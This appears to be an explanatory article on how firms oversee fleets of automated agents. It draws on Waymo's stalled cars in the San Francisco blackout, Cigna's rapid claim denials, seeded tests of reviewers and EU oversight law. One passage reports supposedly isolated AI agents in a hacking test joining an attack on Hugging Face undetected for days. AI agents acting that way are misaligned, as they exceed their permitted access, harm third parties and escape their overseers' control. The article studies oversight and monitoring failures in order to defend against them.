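A firm that sizes its fleet by the average workload its supervisors can handle can still overwhelm them, because the average is a good guide only when agents run into trouble at different times. Agents often share the same model, instructions and company systems, so one fault can make all of them ask for help at once.

### A hundred requests at nine o'clock

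Suppose one supervisor has 100 agents, and each sends one request in an eight-hour day. If each request takes 90 seconds to answer, the supervisor spends two and a half hours answering them, or 31% of the day. If the requests arrive at random, the ordinary queue formula gives an average of just over two minutes from request to answer.

Now suppose the accounts system fails at 9 a.m. and all 100 agents ask what to do with their unfinished jobs. The supervisor still has two and a half hours of work, but the last agent gets its answer at 11:30, and the average agent waits 76 minutes. Utilisation for the day is 31% in both cases, so a manager who looked only at that figure would see no difference.

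The backlog takes even longer to clear if other agents keep sending their usual requests:

time to clear = work in the backlog ÷ (1 − share of time the usual requests take)

If the usual requests take 70% of the supervisor's time, only 30% is left for the backlog, so two and a half hours of backlogged work takes eight hours and 20 minutes to clear.

Better agents can make surges worse. If each agent asked a tenth as often, the same supervisor could take on 1,000 agents with no increase in average load. But an outage that stopped all 1,000 would create 25 hours of work, unless one answer settled many of the requests.

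### What Waymo's remote assistants do

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars can request help from people. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied by letter, as did Zoox, another taxi company, and Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks.

According to Waymo's letter, its remote assistants respond to requests from the car's software. They may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. They don't drive the car or monitor particular vehicles. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and then the assistant returns to a shared pool and takes the next request. Specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles an hour, but at the time of the letter Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

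The software can reject an assistant's advice, but it does not always catch mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

Waymo told the senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio is rough because some vehicles will be parked or charging, and Waymo withheld its own ratio as confidential. It is also unclear how busy the assistants are, because all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help.

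Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had also withheld important figures. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) notes that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. City records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff. That should work for a busy Saturday evening, but a forecast based on ordinary Saturdays won't predict a surge in requests caused by a fire at an electricity substation.

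### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. The timeline below combines that account with the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes.

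| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
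| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |
| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out |

Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. A single burst of questions doesn't seem enough to explain the backlog. If all 829 cars had sent a question at once, and 70 assistants had answered them in ten seconds each, the last car would have had its answer in just under two minutes.

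The real delays probably had several causes. A car that gets permission to cross one dark junction may soon reach another and send another request. Assistants may also need longer to judge a crowded junction, and some would have been busy with cars in other cities. Waymo assigns each request to someone certified for that kind of question, so some assistants on duty may not have been able to help.

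Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area during those 11 hours. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both describe this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure is for stops, and a car could stop more than once. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic or congestion from the power cut caused some of the stops.

The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, but even a short stop can do serious harm in the wrong place. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and emergency responders moved at least two of them.

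The surge also slowed Waymo's phone line for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco quotes the head of the city's emergency department as saying that her staff called the line 31 times and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies like Waymo to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

### What Waymo changed

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution". It said the checks had worked in smaller power cuts and were now being revised to suit a larger fleet. An escalation rule can therefore become unsafe as a fleet grows, even if every car drives as well as before.

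Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, the company suspended rides about 55 minutes after the surge began, and an earlier warning might have shortened that delay. Waymo can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which lets one person give hundreds of cars the information they need, so cars there send fewer confirmation requests.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives also described more training for the staff who answer the emergency line and a system for handling the most serious problems first. They said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added, KQED reports.

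These changes should help in another power cut, but the next surge may have a different cause. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could both knock out traffic lights and damage roads, so cars might need more help just when they had been programmed to request less. KQED has since reported that Waymo's cars were involved in another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

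William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo, arguing that the cars could have avoided the jams if they hadn't needed confirmation. He may be right about the jams, but a car that goes ahead without checking will sometimes be wrong, and a collision may do more harm than a delay. Waymo's published figures don't show how often the assistants stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing, which would be the best evidence for keeping the checks.

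### Spare staff and shared queues

The most obvious way to prepare for a surge is to have more supervisors than an ordinary day requires. The table shows what this would mean for the 100 agents in the earlier example.

| Supervisors | Time to clear 100 simultaneous requests | Share of an ordinary day each spends answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 31% |
| 2 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 16% |
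| 5 | 30 minutes | 6% |
| 15 | About 10 minutes | 2% |

Few firms would pay 15 people to spend 2% of the day answering requests. They could give the extra people other work and call them in when needed, but stand-ins need regular practice to stay familiar with the agents' work. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people or transfer requests to another centre.

Sharing a queue costs less, but it helps only when some supervisors are less busy than others. Suppose two supervisors have 50 agents each. If all of one supervisor's agents ask for help at once, that supervisor needs 75 minutes to answer them alone, or about 38 minutes with the other's help. If all 100 agents ask at once, the supervisors need 75 minutes whether or not they share the queue.

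*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey) gives more detail on the earlier experiment in which pairs of people searching for disaster victims either shared their robots or split them. Pairs that shared robots talked for an average of 178 seconds in a 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs that split them. Among the pairs that shared, those that talked more made fewer errors, though talking may not have been the reason.

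The experiment also tested software that prompted or forced people to switch robots. In some sessions, an alert suggested switching after 30 seconds on the same robot. In others, the software switched to a random robot five seconds after the alert. Neither version improved the search results overall.

Among pairs that split the robots, people who got no alerts took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim who had come into view. The average fell to 88 seconds when the software suggested a switch but rose to 129 when it forced one, perhaps because people needed time to work out what the new robot was doing. A firm that wants quicker answers in a surge should therefore be wary of closing requests while people are still reading them.

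### Holding back new work

When supervisors can't answer requests as fast as they arrive, a firm can at least stop adding to the queue. Zoox says it will make fewer taxis available if its remote staff get too busy. An office could set a similar limit by dividing the longest acceptable wait by the time it takes to answer a request. If no request should wait more than 15 minutes and each answer takes 90 seconds, a single supervisor's agents should take no new jobs once ten requests are waiting.

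This limit reduces output, and customers may have to wait. It also doesn't affect jobs already under way, so it would be little use if 100 working agents all stopped at 9 a.m. It works better when a queue builds up gradually.

Firms can prevent some surges by spacing out the work. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, considered an operator whose vehicles drive themselves except on roundabouts, where each needs the operator's full attention. If the operator controls the vehicles' speed, they can space the vehicles so that no two need help at once. If traffic could push the vehicles closer together, the operator has to send them through the city one at a time, which loses the benefit of having several vehicles.

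Office agents are often easier to space out. If 100 agents start at 9 a.m. and each needs approval for a payment after about 40 minutes, the requests will all arrive at around 9:40. Starting the agents 90 seconds apart would spread the requests over two and a half hours, so the supervisor could answer each as it came in. The last job would still finish at about the same time, because its request would otherwise have waited in the queue for those hours. But spacing out the starts can't prevent a surge that begins with an outage.

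### Where an agent can safely wait

When a self-driving car can't determine whether to cross a junction, standing still for a few seconds is usually safer, but many cars standing still for several minutes can block the streets. A firm choosing a safe default for its agents should therefore consider what would happen if the whole fleet went into that default at once.

Nickerson and Skiena suggest that vehicles able to pull over should wait before the roundabout until the operator is free. Similarly, if nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck on a motorway, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as taking an exit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that such plans assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without help.

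For office agents, the equivalent of pulling over is asking for approval before starting a step that they can't safely leave half-finished. Suppose an agent has to lock an old system while it moves customer records to a new one. A two-hour wait for approval only delays the move if the agent asks before locking the old system, but if it asks afterwards, nobody can look up a customer for those two hours.

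Some defaults are safe for only a limited time. A hundred agents can each hold an invoice overnight without much harm, but if all the payments are due at noon, the firm may owe a hundred late fees by the afternoon.

### Stopping some agents or all of them

If the agents are doing harm, or the queue is out of control, the firm may have to stop them. It can stop one group without stopping the rest if it knows which agents share something, such as instructions or access to a system. If 50 of 200 agents have faulty instructions, the firm can stop those 50 and let the other 150 continue. But it must already have a record of which agents received which instructions, because there may be no time to find out during an emergency.

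Stopping the whole fleet is simpler and makes sense when nobody knows the cause of the problem. But it also stops useful work, including any monitoring the agents were doing, and interrupts some agents in the middle of a task.

An agent might tell the bank to pay £8,400 but stop before recording the payment. When it restarts, it finds an unpaid invoice and pays it again. If 5% of 200 agents are at this point when the firm stops them, the firm could pay ten invoices twice. To prevent this, the firm can give each payment its own reference number, so that the bank's software rejects a second payment with the same number. The agents should also check what the bank has already paid before they continue.

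The two main ways to stop an agent are to let it finish its current step and to cut off its access to the systems it uses. Letting it finish avoids half-finished work and is usually better if the problem is an overloaded queue. If the agent is sending money to a fraudster, the firm should cut off its access to the bank at once and clear up the unfinished work later. Cutting off access also works on an agent that ignores an instruction to stop.

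Waymo's case was in between. The cars weren't attacking anyone, but they couldn't stop where they were. The company had them pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The co-chief executive told the mayor that parking was sometimes better than driving back through the congestion.

If all 100 agents restart at 2 p.m., they may all ask for help again. Restarting ten agents every 15 minutes would give one supervisor time to answer a 90-second request from each before the next ten begin.

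The firm should also keep its means of stopping agents separate from the ordinary queue. In San Francisco, the surge that left cars waiting for answers also made it harder for emergency services to report those cars. A clerk who learns that an agent is paying a fraudster shouldn't have to wait behind 100 routine requests to have it stopped.

### When no request arrives

Most of these measures rely on agents asking for help or on somebody noticing a growing queue. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents did harm and no request reached anyone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

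The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them.

There were no requests, so an alert like Waymo's, which goes off when requests suddenly increase, could not have helped, and neither could more supervisors or a better-organised queue. In San Francisco, anyone on the street could see a car blocking a junction, and the mayor knew which company to text. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but OpenAI did not immediately learn from this that its own agents were responsible.

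To catch such an incident sooner, a firm needs warnings that don't depend on requests from the agents. Software outside the agents' control can raise an alarm when an agent connects to a system it has no reason to use. The firm can also give outsiders a way to report suspicious activity, and keep records that let its staff trace a report to particular agents. OpenAI could have limited the damage most by stopping the agents on 11 July, but it did not identify them as the likely attackers until nine days later.

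## Testing whether the oversight is real and who answers for it

OpenAI's agents did harm without any request reaching a person. Oversight can also fail when a person answers every request on time, if the answers don't depend on what the requests contain. The log then shows a complete set of approvals, and an outsider needs other evidence to tell whether the person considered the requests.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

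A well-documented example from American health insurance predates AI agents. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's illness. If the pair is on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the software pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review them.

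In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about a working week at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and that 50 claims took ten seconds.

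300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, which is about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Letting doctors deny claims in batches also changed which claims Cigna refused. The usual review by a nurse and then a doctor before a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna simply paid many small claims. Batch denials made it worthwhile to refuse them. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

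Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims go through automatically, and that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care. It also says the software matches codes without algorithms or AI, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

Much of this could be true even if ProPublica's figures are correct. The 94% are claims that the software paid without a doctor, so that figure doesn't measure how the doctors handled the rest. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions.

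### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

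At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, which is why the word "allegedly" matters. He dismissed part of the case. Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

By August 2026 only two of the patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. In October the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). No trial has yet established how the doctors reviewed the claims.

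### What makes an approval a judgement

A recorded approval proves only that someone with the right login clicked a button. It reflects a judgement about the request if that person would not have approved a bad one. To catch and stop a bad request, they need the relevant facts, time to read them, enough knowledge to spot a problem and the freedom to refuse.

A fast decision can still rest on careful thought. A doctor could spend a week studying Cigna's list, decide that it was sound, and then sign 50 denials in ten seconds. The doctor would have judged the list, but the 50 signatures would add no further judgment. That might be a reasonable way to handle simple claims, but it isn't what the patients say their plans promised, and it can't account for anything the codes leave out.

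A firm with AI agents has a similar choice. If a rule is good enough to decide a type of request, the firm can let the rule decide and tell people so. If a law or contract requires a person's judgement, the firm has to pay for the time that judgement takes. Having someone sign what the rule has already decided is cheaper, but it misleads customers, and probably the firm's own managers, about whether a person reviewed the request.

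### Tests an outsider could run

An auditor with access to a firm's logs could look for several warning signs. Each has at least one innocent explanation, so they are more convincing together.

| Test | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the time per decision with the time needed to read the request | Many answers come faster than anyone could read | The supervisor had already reviewed a group of identical requests |
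| Compare refusals of routine and risky requests | The supervisor refuses the same share of both | There are too few refusals to compare |
| Compare accuracy early and late in a shift | Accuracy falls in the last hours | Harder requests arrive late in the day |
| Count unanswered requests and find out what the agents did next | Many actions went ahead without an answer | The default was harmless |
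| Plant known bad requests (seeded tests) | Most of them get through | The planted requests were unclear |

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A 120-word request takes half a minute to read once, without time to think about the answer. The auditor should count the answers that came too quickly instead of relying on the average, which one long delay can distort. If a clerk answers 59 requests in two seconds each and leaves one open during an hour-long lunch, the average is 62 seconds.

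Refusal rates are more useful when several supervisors share a queue and software assigns the requests at random. Over a few months, each supervisor should receive about the same share of bad requests. If one refuses 4% and another refuses 0.1%, at least one of them is probably misjudging requests, though the auditor would need to read some of the requests to find out which.

To measure accuracy late in a shift, an auditor can have a second reviewer judge a sample of requests without seeing the supervisors' answers. The auditor should compare each supervisor's late answers with the same person's early ones, a comparison that was not possible in Anthropic's experiment.

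Complaints are a poor substitute for these tests because counting successful appeals misses people who never appeal or who give up partway. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would almost certainly have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

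All this depends on access. ProPublica could report the 1.2 seconds only because it obtained internal records.

### Planting bad requests

Seeded tests measure the ability that matters most, which is whether the supervisor stops a bad request. Suppose a supervisor catches half of all bad requests, and each catch or miss is independent of the others. The chance of missing five seeded requests in a row is

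0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 32, or about 3%

If a supervisor misses all five, the firm has good reason to think their true catch rate is below half. But a firm that tests 32 supervisors who each catch half should expect one of them to miss all five by chance, so it should look more closely before sending a warning letter.

| Supervisor's true catch rate | Chance of missing all five | Chance of catching all five |
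|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 48% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 33% |
| 95% | Less than 0.01% | 77% |

Five tests can therefore expose a very poor reviewer but are too few to show that a reviewer is very good. Showing with 95% confidence that a supervisor catches at least 90% of such requests would take 29 catches in a row, or about six weeks at one test per working day. Pooling a team's results gives a quicker answer about the team, though it can hide one member who catches nothing.

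The firm also has to count how often supervisors refuse harmless requests, because a supervisor who refuses everything will pass every seeded test while stopping the agents' work.

A harder problem is that the tests change how well supervisors perform. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is bad and the firm plants ten more for every 1,000. Bad requests are now about 11 times as common, and experiments on rare targets suggest that people will catch a larger share of them. Supervisors who know about the tests may also read more carefully. If the firm tests for a week and then stops, it will overestimate how well they do for the rest of the year. If the tests never stop, the extra alertness also helps supervisors catch real bad requests.

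Airports use this second approach. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener responds, or fails to respond, the software reveals that the picture was planted. Screeners therefore get regular practice at finding things that rarely appear, with immediate feedback.

But planted images test only the person at the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to his back, and a planted X-ray image can't test whether screeners would find that. The equivalent test for AI agents is to plant a bad invoice where an agent will find it, instead of putting a finished request in the approval queue. This also tests whether the agent and the escalation rule pass the invoice on to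 a person.

A seeded request must be harmless, so the software has to stop the payment if a clerk approves it. It should also resemble a real request, since the added pictures in the search experiments helped only when they resembled the real ones. Supervisors who learn to recognise the tests will pass them and may still miss real fraud. They may also mistake a real fraud for a test and refuse it without telling anyone. The firm can prevent this by revealing each test as soon as the supervisor answers, and by having someone outside the team choose the requests.

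Even a good set of tests covers only the mistakes its designers thought of. A supervisor who stops every planted invoice with a changed bank account may still miss leaked customer data.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk AI system and the one that uses it. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that such systems must be designed to allow human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and override or reverse its decisions. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, they must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. An agent that stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment would probably not be in a safe state.

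Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that screens job applicants would usually be covered. The finance clerk's agents probably would not be, because they only pay suppliers.

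These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

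Neither article sets a minimum share of bad decisions that the overseer must catch. A firm could provide a manual, a stop button and a training course on automation bias, and its supervisors could still approve most of the dangerous requests. People who know about a bias don't necessarily resist it. A regulator might argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per decision lacks the "necessary support", but we don't know how strictly authorities will read that phrase.

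Data protection law deals more directly with token approvals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. According to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid this restriction by adding a token human approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

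In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. By that reasoning, a firm should check how often its supervisors depart from an agent's recommendation, not only who formally makes the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" for a similar test.

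In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that firms preparing for the AI Act look to the GDPR for guidance. The EU has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Limits on machines per person

At least one American rule limits how many machines a person may operate. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules, a remote pilot may fly only one small drone at a time. Operators can apply for a waiver, which is how one person can legally run a light show with hundreds of drones. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules that would let one person oversee several highly automated drones flying beyond the operator's sight.

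No similar limit appears to exist for office agents in American or EU law. The closest rule, in the AI Act, instead sets a minimum number of people per decision. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

A cap on the number of agents each person oversees would be easy to enforce but hard to justify, because the attention agents need depends on how similar their jobs are, and a firm could meet the cap by giving each agent more work. A limit on the requests each person reviews per hour would address the problem of limited attention more directly. European airport security has a similar rule, which normally requires screeners to take a break from X-ray images after 20 minutes.

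### The person nearest the accident

Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend a human check on government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, he says, the policies create a false sense of security and allow agencies to adopt faulty systems while the people operating them take the blame.

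Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public can review the proposal. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human overseers. For a firm with AI agents, his approach would mean running seeded tests before adding agents, and treating a failed test as a reason not to add them.

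In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car hit a woman crossing the road while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety practices and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's lapse was serious, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually needed no help, a task people are known to do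 badly.

There is still a good case for naming a person responsible for a decision. Someone harmed by it, such as a supplier who hasn't been paid, needs to be able to reach a person who can explain it and put it right, rather than just being told that AI did it. A named person also has a reason to refuse a bad decision.

Choosing the right person to hold responsible is difficult. It is fair to hold a clerk responsible for approving a forged invoice if the clerk had six minutes and all the facts on the screen. If the clerk had five seconds, it is better to question whoever decided that one clerk should supervise 200 agents. A firm could therefore name a supervisor to answer for individual decisions and a manager to answer for the number of agents, the escalation rule and the staffing. The manager should be senior enough to reduce the number of agents, since otherwise the firm has only added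 a second person to blame for failures they could not prevent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from different firms deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, points out that some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach. A purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might agree on a bad contract even though each followed its own firm's rules. If each firm named a responsible person, the other would at least know whom to contact.

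### Overload that nobody notices

Reid and colleagues also list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. This can be hard to notice from inside a firm, because an overloaded supervisor doesn't always leave a backlog.

Suppose a clerk receives 40 requests an hour and spends 90 seconds on each, and the number then doubles to 80. If the clerk keeps reading at the same speed, the backlog grows by 40 requests every hour, and somebody will soon complain. If the clerk spends 45 seconds on each instead, the backlog doesn't grow, no agent waits longer than before, and the firm's figures show that productivity has doubled. The clerk may be missing far more bad requests, but the log doesn't distinguish a bad request that was approved from a good one.

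If reviewers handle more requests by spending less time on each, an alarm on queue length won't go off. The firm also needs an alarm for this drop in time per decision, and a seeded test or two on the same day would show whether accuracy has fallen too.

### Rotation, training and the authority to refuse work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train supervisors to recognise signs of fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention and help them maintain their skills in the work itself. These measures are still largely untested on people supervising AI agents, but they cost little compared with a fraudulent payment, and a firm that already runs seeded tests can use those tests to check whether the measures help.

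Rotating clerks every hour between answering approval requests and paying invoices by hand can rest their attention and keep them familiar with the suppliers. Moving them from one approval queue to another provides much less of either benefit. However, rotating clerks out of approval work means twice as many people must share it, unless somebody would have had to check the hand-paid invoices anyway.

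Training should include real mistakes. A clerk might study six fraudulent invoices that colleagues approved, with the clue in each one pointed out. This gives the clerk something specific to look for, while telling supervisors that automation bias exists may do little. The firm's own seeded tests will supply new examples every month.

Supervisors also need the authority to refuse work, both by rejecting single requests and by stopping the agents from taking new jobs when the queue passes an agreed limit. They should be able to do this without first asking a manager whose targets depend on the agents' output. Performance measures can undermine this authority. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The company says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but a doctor gets no credit on such a scorecard for stopping to read a file.

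A firm can check whether supervisors have real authority to pause the agents by counting how often they use it. If the queue has passed its limit 50 times in a year and no supervisor has ever paused the agents, the supervisors probably don't believe they are allowed to.
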